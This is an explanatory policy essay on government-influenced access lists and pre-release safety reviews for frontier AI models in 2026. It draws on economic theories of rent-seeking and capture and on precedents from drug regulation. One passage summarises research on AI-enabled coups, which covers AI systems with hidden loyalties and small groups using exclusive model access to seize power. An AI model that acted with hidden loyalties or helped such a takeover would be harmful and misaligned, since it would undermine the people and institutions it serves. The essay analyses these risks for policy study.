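# Government-Approved Access to Frontier AI and Safety Review Before Release

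## What a safety review decides and what an access list decides

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. For most of the industry's history, developers tested a model and then sold it to any customer who accepted the published terms. In 2026, developers released several of the strongest models first, or only, to selected organisations, and the US government began to influence the selection. Critics say this gives lasting economic and political power to the people who choose the organisations, the companies that sell the models and the firms that get access.

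On 26 June 2026, OpenAI began selling a new model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 organisations, although it wanted to sell it to everyone. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the company's safety tests and the government request that led it to limit the release. The figure of 20 comes from Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. Who could buy the model at launch had become a separate question from whether it was safe enough to sell.

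A safety review is a test of a model before release, used to decide whether the developer may release it and with what safeguards. An access list names the organisations that may use a model while others may not. The US government and the developers call an organisation on such a list a "trusted partner".

### How a model reaches its users

A developer's own staff and automated agents use a model before anyone outside the company sees it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, observes that many earlier governance proposals overlooked this internal use. In August 2026, the White House and developers agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing models, which the White House did not publish. The framework apparently does cover internal use, since sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that developers' employees would have only limited access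 to a model while the government examined it.

Outside testers, who are not customers, run the model to look for dangerous capabilities or bad behaviour. They usually get limited access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), though this varies widely. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a deal under which OpenAI shares unfinished versions of its models, source code and training data with evaluators. These evaluators see more than any ordinary customer does, but they still can't build a product on the model.

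In a limited preview, only customers on the access list can use the model, and they use it for real work. In a general release, any customer who accepts the published terms can use it. The time between the two is the exclusive window. Some developers also publish the trained parameters, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download and run it, and the developer cannot recall it.

A safety review can take place before any of these steps, but an access list applies only to the preview, which a developer can skip.

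### The two decisions compared

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those who are excluded. Safety reviews and access lists differ in their answers to these questions.

| Question | Safety review | Access list |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the judgement | A model | A customer |
| Criteria | Capabilities, behaviour under test, strength of the safeguards | Whatever the chooser thinks relevant: sector, security record, nationality, an existing contract |
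| Who decides | The developer, an outside evaluator or a public body | The developer, officials, or both together |
| What follows from a pass | Any customer may use the model | Only the customer that passed may use it |
| End of the restriction | The model passes, or a deadline runs out | Whoever keeps the list opens it, often with no date |
| Appeal | The developer can fix the fault and submit again | Often none, because there was no application to reject |
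| Who bears the cost | The developer and the reviewer pay for tests; all customers wait alike | Excluded organisations and their customers wait while rivals work |

Safety reviews and access lists are distinct in principle, but American practice in 2026 mixes them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains both. A model is a "covered frontier model" if the director of the National Security Agency decides that its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days, and may work with the government to select trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

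The 30-day review comes before a covered model's release to the trusted partners on the list, not before its general release. The order sets no date for releasing the model to everyone else. Its closing provisions create no enforceable rights, so the order gives an excluded company no basis to sue.

Neither the safety review nor the access list has clear criteria. Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it, with nobody outside to catch errors, and that "trusted partner" has no established criteria. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute,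 argues that an evaluation exists to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, and that a secret one cannot do this. The argument is right but incomplete, because secrecy does different harm in a review than in an access list. Everyone gets the same badly tested model if a secret review is sloppy, whereas a firm excluded from a secret list doesn't know what it would have to change to get in.

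The GPT-5.6 preview shows that an organisation left off an access list may have little to appeal against. OpenAI's customer help page, *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, says there was no public application or waitlist, and support staff could not add anyone. OpenAI contacted selected organisations that already had an account representative.

Safety review costs the American taxpayer little, perhaps too little. The federal centre that tests models has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Developers will pay for some of the remaining review work. Those that signed a White House accord in September agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord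 on Thursday* (2026). Who pays the reviewer affects how far a review can be trusted, even by people who prefer reviews to access lists.

A serious objection to drawing the line this way is that a model's danger depends partly on who holds it. A hospital's security team can use a program that finds software flaws to fix them, but an extortionist can use the same program to break in. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce lists who gets access as one of the things that matter to an evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, doubts that much can be inferred from test results beyond the settings of the test. If they are right, no review can certify a model for every possible user, and safety requires some attention to users, though not necessarily through a closed list of 20 names.

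### Both, either or neither

A government or developer can use the two instruments together or apart, and recent practice has examples of all four combinations.

GPT-5.6 had both a safety review and an access list. OpenAI ran its own tests, showed the model to the government and then sold it to customers on the list. The headline sentence of OpenAI's announcement reads as a protest, but the announcement also gives uncertainty about the model's capabilities as a reason for a phased release.

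The nearest example of safety review without an access list is the EU's AI Office, which RUSI points to. The office has a published legal power under the AI Act to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models, with independent experts if it wishes. Evaluating a model under that power does not involve choosing its customers. The example is imperfect because the power is not tied to the period before release.

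An access list can also exist for reasons unrelated to a safety review. In the June announcement, OpenAI promised select customers a very fast version of the same model, running on Cerebras chips, while it expanded capacity. OpenAI had tested the model, but the tests had nothing to do with this list. Cases like this help test the critics' claim. If firms on a capacity list gained an equally lasting advantage, the government's role in choosing firms would not explain it.

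Neither a safety review under the US framework nor an access list applied to GLM-5.3-Flash, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released on 26 August 2026. The framework excludes open models, whatever tests Z.ai ran itself, and the model's MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence, lets anyone use it. Z.ai released its larger model two days later on stricter terms. The investor Tunguz notes that companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that host it as a service must pass a Z.ai "security review" before commercial use. That review assesses the customer rather than the model, so it counts here as a condition of access.

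Some proposals would make the combination of review and list permanent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access should depend on demonstrated safety and narrow as a model's capability, autonomy and potential for harm rise. Anonymous users could have deliberately limited models, registered users stronger ones, and only vetted organisations those at or near the frontier. Even if each model moved down a tier as better ones arrived, there would always be a list, because some model is always at the frontier. The organisations on the list would always have access to more capable models than everyone else.

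### When only the dangerous functions are restricted

A middle option between a closed list and an open sale is to release the model to everyone but limit its most dangerous functions to verified users. With GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6, developers who verified themselves got more of the model's cyber capabilities than the general public, according to Neowin.

The safeguards work in layers. The developer trains the model to refuse prohibited requests, such as help with an attack. A separate program, called a classifier, checks the output as the model produces it. In OpenAI's version, if the classifier flags a high-risk case, the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation, and it withholds the answer if that model finds a violation. Verified defenders can then use sensitive functions that stay closed to everyone else. OpenAI concedes that its safeguards sometimes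 block legitimate work, because defence and attack look alike at the start.

This is still a judgement about customers, and some can be unfairly left out. But a company that fails verification loses access to only one set of the model's functions, and it can know what proof it lacked. Companies could not use this kind of verification to enter the GPT-5.6 preview, which was by invitation.

### Three groups of gatekeepers

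A gatekeeper is anyone whose decision determines whether others can use a model. People who warn of a new "gatekeeping class" may mean any of three groups, which want different things.

An access list gives officials discretion over who can use a model, and an official who can refuse a customer can ask for something in return for approval, whether or not anyone earns money from it. Developers decided who got their most powerful models until the summer of 2026, when the administration began to dictate the choice, according to a CNBC report reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves private companies' releases. OpenAI says it "shared" its partners' participation with the government, while Axios describes the government as approving the partners.

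Any gain to developers comes through price and market position. A developer that chooses to withhold its best model from most customers may be able to charge the rest more. It is less clear that a developer benefits when it withholds the model at the government's request and complains, although a developer that did benefit could easily complain too. Nolan reports a different worry among smaller and open-source labs, that customers may come to prefer closed models because they are "government-approved". The review itself would then favour large developers, even without an access list.

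A bank or security company admitted early can use the better model to serve customers that its rivals cannot yet serve. If its contract allows it to build the model into products for others, it also controls who can use the model through those products. For the GPT-5.6 preview, whether an organisation could do this depended on its agreement with OpenAI.

Evidence about one group is not enough to reach a conclusion about another. For example, officials might keep their leverage for years even if the admitted firms lose their head start in a month.

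### What would count as entrenchment

An advantage during the exclusive window is a rent, meaning income that a firm earns because others keep its competitors out. It becomes entrenchment only if it outlasts the restriction that created it or lets the firm prolong that restriction.

Whether an advantage outlasts the restriction is, in principle, measurable. Let $Y_A(t)$ be the average result of admitted firms at time $t$, for instance their market share, and $Y_X(t)$ that of similar firms that were left out. The restriction begins at time $0$ and ends with general release at time $T$. The advantage due to the list is then roughly

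$$E(t) = [Y_A(t) - Y_X(t)] - [Y_A(0) - Y_X(0)].$$

The subtraction is needed because lists tend to start with firms that were already ahead, such as those with an account representative. A positive $E$ is expected before $T$, and it proves little a few weeks after $T$ because customers switch suppliers slowly. If $E$ is still clearly positive once the next generation of models is on general sale, that would support the critics, though the estimate would be only as good as the match between the two groups.

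Prolonging the restriction means pushing $T$ back or ensuring that the next model has its own $T$. The signs would be longer exclusive windows, the same names on successive lists, beneficiaries who lobby to keep the restriction, or a temporary procedure that becomes standard. This is the main test for officials, because they have no market share to compare. Shorter windows and longer lists would be evidence against the claim.

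A theoretical paper, *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), shows why both tests are necessary. It finds that when a provider excludes a fraction of paying customers from its best model, the resulting rents last as long as the provider withholds that model. On that account, the rents become entrenchment only if something prolongs them after general release, or if the provider has reason to keep delaying that release.

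The evidence is indirect. It consists of economic models, histories of other industries in which officials or incumbents controlled entry, documents and press reports on the releases of 2026, and measurements of how quickly rivals catch up with a leading model. Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on access lists, in which similar applicants would be given places by lottery. Firms do seem to want the places. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". This demand is good evidence that companies expect a rent, but much weaker evidence about whether the rent would last.

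## How exclusive access could become lasting power in theory

Firms that expect to profit from a place on an access list will spend money to get one. Economists have studied this kind of spending, mostly on import licences, and critics of access lists can borrow most of their argument from that work. Some of it needs adjusting because software, unlike imported steel, costs almost nothing to copy.

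### What firms spend to win a place

*The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (Krueger, 1974) examines what happens when a government caps imports. If fewer goods come in than people want to buy, the domestic price rises above the world price, and whoever holds an import licence keeps the difference, which is called a rent. Economists call firms' efforts to win these rents rent-seeking.

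How firms compete for import licences depends on how officials allocate them. If officials allocate licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms build capacity they don't need. If officials divide them among all applicants, too many small importers enter the trade, and each handles less than it efficiently could. If officials decide case by case, firms travel or move to the capital, hire officials' relatives, offer officials jobs after retirement, or pay bribes. An access list without published criteria is closest to the case-by-case method. A list that favoured firms with large security departments would be closer to the capacity rule, and some firms would build such departments mainly to qualify.

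Krueger's model puts a figure on the waste. People leave farming to chase licences until the average income from importing and licence-chasing falls to the farm wage $A'$:

$$A' = \frac{p_D M}{L_D + L_R}$$

Here $p_D$ is the importers' margin on each unit, $M$ is the quantity imported, $L_D$ is the number of people who import and $L_R$ is the number who only seek licences. The total rent is what importers earn beyond the farm wage for their work, or $p_D M - A' L_D$. Substituting the first equation gives $A' L_R$, which is what the licence-seekers would have produced on farms. Competition for the rent therefore uses up all of it. The rent exactly equals the lost farm output only if the farm wage stays constant as people return to farming; otherwise the rent somewhat overstates the loss.

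The rents can be large. Krueger estimated rents at 7.3% of national income in India in 1964, and rents from import licences alone at about 15% of gross national product in Turkey in 1968. Both figures are rough, and the Turkish one is extrapolated from a sample covering about a tenth of imports. Both also come from economies where the state controlled a great deal of trade, so they can't be used to estimate what a place on one AI access list is worth.

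A tariff that cut imports by the same amount as a quota would do less harm because the treasury would collect the price difference, although firms do lobby for exemptions from tariffs. Krueger also finds that banning an import can be better than a quota, because there are no licences for firms to spend money pursuing. Similarly, a safety review that delays a model for every customer gives none of them a reason to lobby for a place on an approved list.

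Officials can reduce what firms spend on seeking access by deciding in advance who gets it, but this openly favours one group. Letting firms compete looks fairer but leads to more spending. Krueger worried that under either approach, people who see others get rich through connections would stop trusting markets and demand more intervention, which would create more licences to compete for.

Access to a model differs from an import licence in two ways. First, another importer uses up part of a quota, while another customer uses only some computing capacity, so most of the scarcity comes from the list of approved customers. Second, the developer knows which customers are on the list and can charge them accordingly. If it charges the full value of early access, the developer captures the gain, and the admitted firms have no rent left and little reason to lobby.

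### Why admitted firms would want a short list

A rent gives its holders a reason to defend the restriction that produces it. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, explains why American oil refiners didn't ask for cash instead of import quotas. The quotas cost the public at least $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. He argues that a subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it. An industry with political influence therefore usually prefers control over who may enter, which limits the number of beneficiaries.

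Stigler concluded that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This works because each consumer loses too little to study the matter or vote on it, while each firm gains enough to pay for a campaign. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the point that small, compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. One of his examples of entry control was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which was created in 1938 and had not admitted one new major airline by the time he wrote. Another was trucking, where the number of licensed carriers kept falling even though truckers submitted more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates.

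An access list is an unusually direct form of entry control because it names the firms that benefit. Twenty admitted firms can easily agree that they prefer a short list. It matters little whether they asked for it. Stigler allows that the state may impose regulation on an industry, and a firm can learn to value a restriction it never requested.

A rule can also have a real public purpose and still help one competitor against another. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, partly to protect the roads. Stigler found that states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, which fits that purpose. But he also found that states set stricter limits where railways had mostly short hauls, on which trucks competed best. So even if an access list has a sound security reason, somebody may also be using it to keep rivals out.

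Some of Stigler's evidence suggests that exclusive access might not last. Occupations whose members mostly worked for businesses were less likely to be licensed, because employers had the motive and the means to resist licensing. The excluded customers of a frontier model include banks, software companies and other firms with lobbyists, so they should resist far more effectively than the oil consumers did. The political process also favored small firms more than the market did. The smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil input, compared with 3.8% for the largest. By the same logic, politicians would push to extend an access list to smaller firms.

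Stigler's statistics on occupational licensing are also weak, since more than half of the coefficients are insignificant. According to another ProMarket essay, he "overclaims" in his most famous line. The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a less absolute version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). That version is enough for the critics, who need only show that admitted firms have a motive to prolong a list and a fair chance of succeeding.

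### How early access could become market share

A firm can gain by raising its rivals' costs even if they stay in business. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, contrasted this strategy with selling below cost, which loses money now in the hope of higher prices later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable at once, because the rivals cut output and the firm can then charge more or sell more.

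One example is an American case in which the retailer Broadway-Hale may have persuaded suppliers to stop serving a competitor, Klor's. Another case is closer to exclusive use of an AI model. According to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly made contracts in 1914 under which electric utilities would withhold power from rival producers, even though Alcoa wasn't buying that power.

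Salop and Scheffman also work out when the strategy pays. Suppose a dominant firm keeps its output constant. It gains if

$$\Delta p > \Delta AC,$$

where $\Delta p$ is the price rise that follows from its rivals' higher costs and $\Delta AC$ is the increase in its own average cost. The price rise is larger when the rivals' costs go up a lot and when customers can't easily do without the product. If customers would simply walk away at a higher price, the firm gains nothing. In a later paper, Salop and Scheffman (1987) add that the strategy doesn't necessarily require market power of the classical kind, so a medium-sized admitted firm might benefit too.

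With a government-directed list, an admitted firm gets this advantage without doing anything beyond security checks and paperwork, which add to its own costs. Its rivals must use a weaker model, or more staff, to do the same work. If the next-best model they can buy is nearly as good, their costs hardly change and the advantage is negligible. The advantage could be considerable if that model is much worse at something customers badly want, such as finding flaws in their software.

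Developers could use a version of this strategy too, because many of them also sell applications. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes access to models as a chokepoint. A developer sets the terms of access, so it could charge companies with rival applications more or cut them off. An access list imposed in the name of security would give the developer a respectable reason to refuse its rivals.

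Harming an excluded firm doesn't necessarily harm the public, though. In a reply to two advocates of the theory, Liebeler points out that private plaintiffs in American antitrust cases usually lose unless they show damage to competition in the market as a whole. If ten admitted banks compete hard with each other, their customers may pay no more than before, even if the list is unfair to an eleventh bank.

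### How officials could turn access into political power

An official who decides which firms may use a valuable input can reward supporters and punish critics without passing a law or spending public money. The official will seldom have to carry out a threat, because a firm that hopes to be approved next time has reason to keep quiet now. The power therefore comes from future decisions. A firm that already has access to a model going on general sale in two weeks has little to fear, unless the same officials will also choose who gets the next model.

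Stigler describes politics as a market in which an industry gives a party votes and resources in exchange for favorable regulation. Competition between parties limits what a party can demand, since voters can replace one that asks for too much. That check works poorly if voters can't see who was given access or why.

*A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2006), the working paper behind the 2009 book *Violence and Social Orders*, offers a more ambitious theory of why rulers restrict access at all. It begins with two armed leaders, neither of whom can safely disarm first. Land and labour produce more in peacetime, so each leader can gain by recognising the other's exclusive right to the land and labour he already controls. Both would lose that extra income if they fought, which makes their promises of peace believable. The leaders then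 grant exclusive rights to traders and others, who support the coalition because their incomes depend on it. Newcomers would reduce the income from these rights and so weaken the reason to keep the peace, so the coalition keeps newcomers out.

North and colleagues call this a limited access order. In an open access order, people can freely form businesses and political parties, and competition between them keeps society stable. Rents exist there too, but competitors erode them. Applied to AI, the theory adds to Stigler's account that admitted firms would support the officials who run the list as well as defend the list itself.

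The comparison with warlords fits poorly in a country with elections and independent courts, and the theory doesn't clearly favour the critics even if one accepts it. North and colleagues argue that economic and political access tend to be open or limited together. Kling, in *North, Weingast, and Wallis*, summarises their book as saying that either almost nobody or almost everybody may form a rival organisation, with nothing in between. On that reading, one closed list in an otherwise open society should come under attack and probably collapse. A critic could reply that limiting access to the most important input in the economy might eventually close politics as well. That is possible, but it is unclear from the theory how much of the economy would first have to depend on the list.

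The most extreme version of the political argument is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), where Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. They treat exclusive access as a separate risk factor, alongside AI systems that obey a single leader and systems with hidden loyalties. Unlike the other two, exclusive access is a risk even before armies or ministries have installed AI, because a few people could use a very capable model to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a political takeover.

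They argue that different groups could restrain each other if everyone had such capabilities, but they expect access to narrow. Training costs keep rising, a developer whose AI does its own research might pull far ahead, and a government might merge several projects into one. Inside a project, executives or officials could demand unrestricted use, citing productivity or national security. A group with a large enough lead could then extend it and entrench itself by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

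Forethought's argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development and hacking, which it describes as far beyond the systems of early 2025. The argument also supports opponents of access lists less than it may seem to. Forethought worries most about executives and officials, who can use a model before any customer does, so adding companies to the list would not remove their head start. It expects developers to keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public for safety reasons and recommends sharing them with several independent parties, which is itself a kind of access list. A list of twenty banks and software suppliers would be a poor check on the executive branch, because a check needs members who are independent of that branch, such as a legislature with its own technical staff.

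### A worked example with invented numbers

These arguments all depend on whether an advantage accumulates from one model to the next. A small calculation with invented numbers shows when it would, but it isn't a forecast.

Suppose that while access is exclusive, admitted firms gain 10 percentage points of market share a year (about 0.83 points a month) over similar excluded firms. Once access is open, the admitted firms lose a tenth of their remaining lead each month as rivals catch up. A new model arrives every four months, and the same firms always get it first.

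Let $w$ be the exclusive window in months, $g$ the monthly gain, $d$ the share of the lead lost in each open month, and $m$ the number of months between models. If the lead is $P$ at the end of one window, it shrinks to $P(1-d)^{m-w}$ before the next model arrives. The next window adds $gw$. After many models the peak stops changing, so

$$P = P(1-d)^{m-w} + gw, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad P = \frac{gw}{1-(1-d)^{m-w}}.$$

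The table gives the eventual peak, first with a monthly loss of a tenth and then with rivals catching up twice as fast.

| Exclusive window for each model | Peak lead, losing 10% a month | Peak lead, losing 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| One month | 3.1 points | 1.7 points |
| Two months | 8.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Three months | 25 points | 12.5 points |
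| Four months (access never opens) | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A two-month window is four times as long as a half-month window but produces more than six times the lead, because it gives admitted firms more time to gain and leaves rivals less time to catch up. If models arrived every three months instead of every four, the peak lead with two-month windows would rise from 8.8 points to 16.7.

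A single two-month window has a much smaller effect. It creates a lead of 1.7 points, and less than half a point remains after a year of open access. Even a single six-month delay creates a lead of at most 5 points, less than repeated two-month windows eventually produce. With repeated windows, the lead grows slowly, reaching about 4 points with the third model and 6 with the sixth, nearly two years after the start. Someone who measured the effect after one or two releases would probably conclude that it was harmless.

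Faster catching up roughly halves the lead in most rows, but it makes no difference in the last one, which has no open period in which rivals could catch up. Real leads would have a limit, since no firm can gain more than the whole market. The constant monthly gain is the least realistic assumption, because admitted firms would find it harder to win customers as fewer remained. The example also assumes that the same firms get early access every time. If the firms changed each time, much of the advantage would cancel out.

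### Why the advantage might not last

A developer that has already paid to train a model loses sales while access is limited to a list of approved firms. If it releases a new model every four months, a two-month window takes up half the time that each model is its newest. The developer can recover some of the lost revenue by charging the approved firms more, but 20 buyers would have to pay far more to make up for the loss of the rest of the market. Developers who sell mainly to the general public should therefore want short windows, and their complaints about long ones may well be sincere.

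Competition from rival developers makes withholding a model even more expensive. If one company keeps its best model for a few customers, another can sell a similar model to everyone else. This competition is a good check on a restriction that a single developer chooses, but a poor one if the government asks every leading American developer to restrict its models at the same time. Stigler observed that industries with more than a few firms often need public authority to hold a pricing arrangement together. A common access list could similarly keep developers to a shared restriction, even if nobody intended it. Foreign and open-weight models would then be the main outside competition.

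A temporary rent might also pay for useful research. Corrigan cites economic research in which innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, because firms with thin margins can't afford risky projects. AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, whose work led to semiconductors and solar cells. But AT&T also withheld the answering machine and the speakerphone because it feared they would hurt its business. After a 1956 settlement forced the company to license its patents for free, follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. This history supports letting inventors profit from their inventions, but it is a poor argument for stopping other firms from building on those inventions.

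The best case for a list concerns software security. Suppose a new model finds software flaws better than any earlier tool. If the companies that maintain the main operating systems, browsers and network equipment get it a few weeks early, they can find flaws and release fixes before attackers have the same tool. A browser update protects everyone who installs it, including firms left off the list. The benefit doesn't spread this way when a bank uses the same model to win customers.

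Several things have to go right for this to work:

- Attackers must not already have a comparable model, whether stolen or bought from another developer.
- Admitted firms must maintain software that others use, and must spend the window repairing it.
- Users must install the repairs quickly, because a published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was.
- Organisations that write their own software need help of some other kind, since nobody else's repairs will fix it.

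The last condition is easy to overlook. A more secure browser does not fix the weaknesses in a hospital's old custom-built systems, and the hospital may face stronger attackers on the day of general release without a chance to prepare.

The defensive argument supports a short window anyway, because defenders will tend to find the easiest flaws first, so each extra week probably prevents less harm than the week before. In the worked example, each extra week also adds more to the admitted firms' lead than the week before. Eventually the extra protection no longer justifies the extra advantage, and this happens sooner if many of the admitted firms don't fix flaws for anyone else.

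### What each theory predicts

Each theory implies something that investigators could look for in lobbying records, prices, market shares or the lists themselves.

| Theory | What should appear if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rent-seeking (Krueger) | Firms spend more on lobbyists and former officials before each list | Firms make little effort to get in, or developers charge them the full value of early access |
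| Capture (Stigler) | Admitted firms lobby to prolong the list and to make entry harder | Excluded businesses organise and the list soon widens or ends |
| Raising rivals' costs (Salop and Scheffman) | Admitted firms gain share or raise prices, most of all where rivals lack a good substitute | Excluded firms do as well with another model |
| Limited access order (North and colleagues) | Admitted firms support the officials who chose them, and critics lose places | Open critics of the government get places and keep them |
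| Exclusive access as a coup risk (Forethought) | Executives and officials hold a growing lead in capability over legislatures and rivals | Independent bodies get the same capabilities at about the same time |
| Defenders first | Members repair widely used software during the window, and general release follows | Many members repair nothing for others, or the list continues after the repairs are out |

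Some of these observations fit more than one theory. A list full of large security companies is consistent with both capture and a sincere plan to protect the public. The difference shows later, when the repairs have gone out and somebody has to decide whether to open access. Lobbying is ambiguous too, because firms may spend heavily on an advantage that lasts only weeks if they expect it to be profitable.

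Political pressure is the hardest to detect. A company that keeps quiet to protect its place on an approved list leaves no record of what it would otherwise have said. Investigators would have to compare how firms behaved before and after they came to depend on the list, or find a case in which officials removed a critic without giving a convincing security reason.

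## Evidence from drugs, hospitals, tariffs and encryption

For decades, American officials have decided who may sell or use certain drugs, hospital equipment, imported metals, encryption software and dangerous pathogens. None is much like a frontier model, but the rules differ in ways that help test the theories. Some require officials to judge the product, others require them to judge the customer, and in a few industries established firms can also argue against newcomers.

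### Drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs, not the people who buy them. Once it approves a drug, any doctor can normally prescribe it, so drug approval is the closest precedent for a safety review of AI models before release. Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug, and the maker only had to show that the drug was safe. The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments removed the deadline, required proof that the drug worked, and gave the FDA control over clinical trials. Congress acted after thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, although the FDA had already kept it off the American market under the old law.

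Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the law, he fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

$$n_t = a + bX_{t-2} + cP_{t-2} - kN_{t-1}$$

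$n_t$ is the number of new drugs in year $t$, and $N_{t-1}$ is the number companies had introduced by the year before. $X$ and $P$ measure prescriptions sold and spending on doctors about two years earlier, because a new drug took roughly that long to develop. A growing market makes companies want more drugs on sale, and each year they close a share $k$ of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. Peltzman estimated that share at two-thirds. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number averaged 25 fewer, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

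Peltzman estimated his equation's four coefficients from only fifteen yearly observations. The decline in new drugs also began before the law, with the number falling from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. The equation accounts for that earlier drop and predicts a recovery, which never came. His comparison with Britain is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the equation. The United States got 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

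Having fewer new drugs would benefit patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been selling bad drugs with exaggerated claims, demand for them would have fallen as doctors gained experience. He compared how demand for new drugs changed over time before and after the law, and concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved on bad ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. This calculation leaves out drug safety and assumes that doctors learn reliably from experience, because it counts a useless drug as valuable if they keep prescribing it. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the paper in the same journal, and economists have continued to study the subject since.

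Some later work supports Peltzman's view that delay does a lot of harm. *Peltzman Revisited* looks at two occasions when the FDA made approval easier. In 2017, Congress renewed the fee programme for generic drugs, which lowered barriers to making them. More manufacturers entered and consumer prices fell. This discouraged innovation, but consumers gained more from competition than they lost. The faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had even larger net benefits. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* adds that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as regulation raised its cost and risk.

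The size of the effect Peltzman found doesn't carry over to AI, because clinical trials take years, while the review under Executive Order 14409 lasts up to 30 days. He also couldn't separate the effect of removing the deadline from the effect of requiring proof that a drug works. The comparison shows that a review can do harm even when it treats all customers alike, and that older products benefit when new ones arrive late. But drug approval gave no company the right to use a new medicine while its competitors waited.

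### Restricted drugs and the samples that competitors needed

Some drugs are so dangerous that the FDA allows them on the market only if the manufacturer runs a safety programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The strictest of these programmes limit who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. Thalidomide returned in 1998 as a treatment for a complication of leprosy, under tight controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

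These controls gave manufacturers a way to block cheaper copies. A company that wants to sell a generic version must show the FDA that its product acts in the body like the original, so it needs samples of the original to test. It can normally buy them from a wholesaler, but ordinary wholesalers don't stock drugs under restricted distribution. The generic company then has to ask the manufacturer, which could refuse and cite the safety programme. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017) explains that without samples, the generic company couldn't finish its tests or complete its application. The manufacturer could therefore keep its monopoly even when no valid patent protected the drug.

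The FDA never judged whether the generic was safe, because it never received a complete application. In 2014, the generic drug maker Mylan sued Celgene, which sold thalidomide and a related cancer drug, over this kind of refusal. They settled in 2019.

Original manufacturers could also cause delay by dragging out negotiations over safety programmes, which the law generally required them to share with generic companies. A bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee considered described "bad faith negotiations" over these shared systems as a way to delay generic approval.

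Estimates of the damage come mostly from interested parties. A 2014 study sponsored by the generic drug industry, which the Congressional Research Service cites, put the cost of misused REMS and other restricted distribution programmes at $5.4 billion a year, of which the federal government bore a third. Defenders answered that such programmes are rare, and that the FDA restricts distribution only when it would otherwise keep the drug off the market. That is a good reason to restrict sales to patients, but a poor one to refuse a laboratory that wants a few boxes for testing under safe conditions.

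In December 2019, Congress passed the CREATES Act, which gives generic drug companies a right to buy samples. FDA's *Access to Product Samples* describes how a company can sue a manufacturer that refuses to sell. If the company wins, the court orders the sale, makes the manufacturer pay the company's legal costs and may add a financial penalty. The law, printed in the U.S. Code as *Actions For Delays of Generic Drugs and Biosimilar Biological Products* (2023), requires the manufacturer to sell on fair terms, which it defines as a non-discriminatory price no higher than the latest wholesale price, on-time delivery and no additional conditions.

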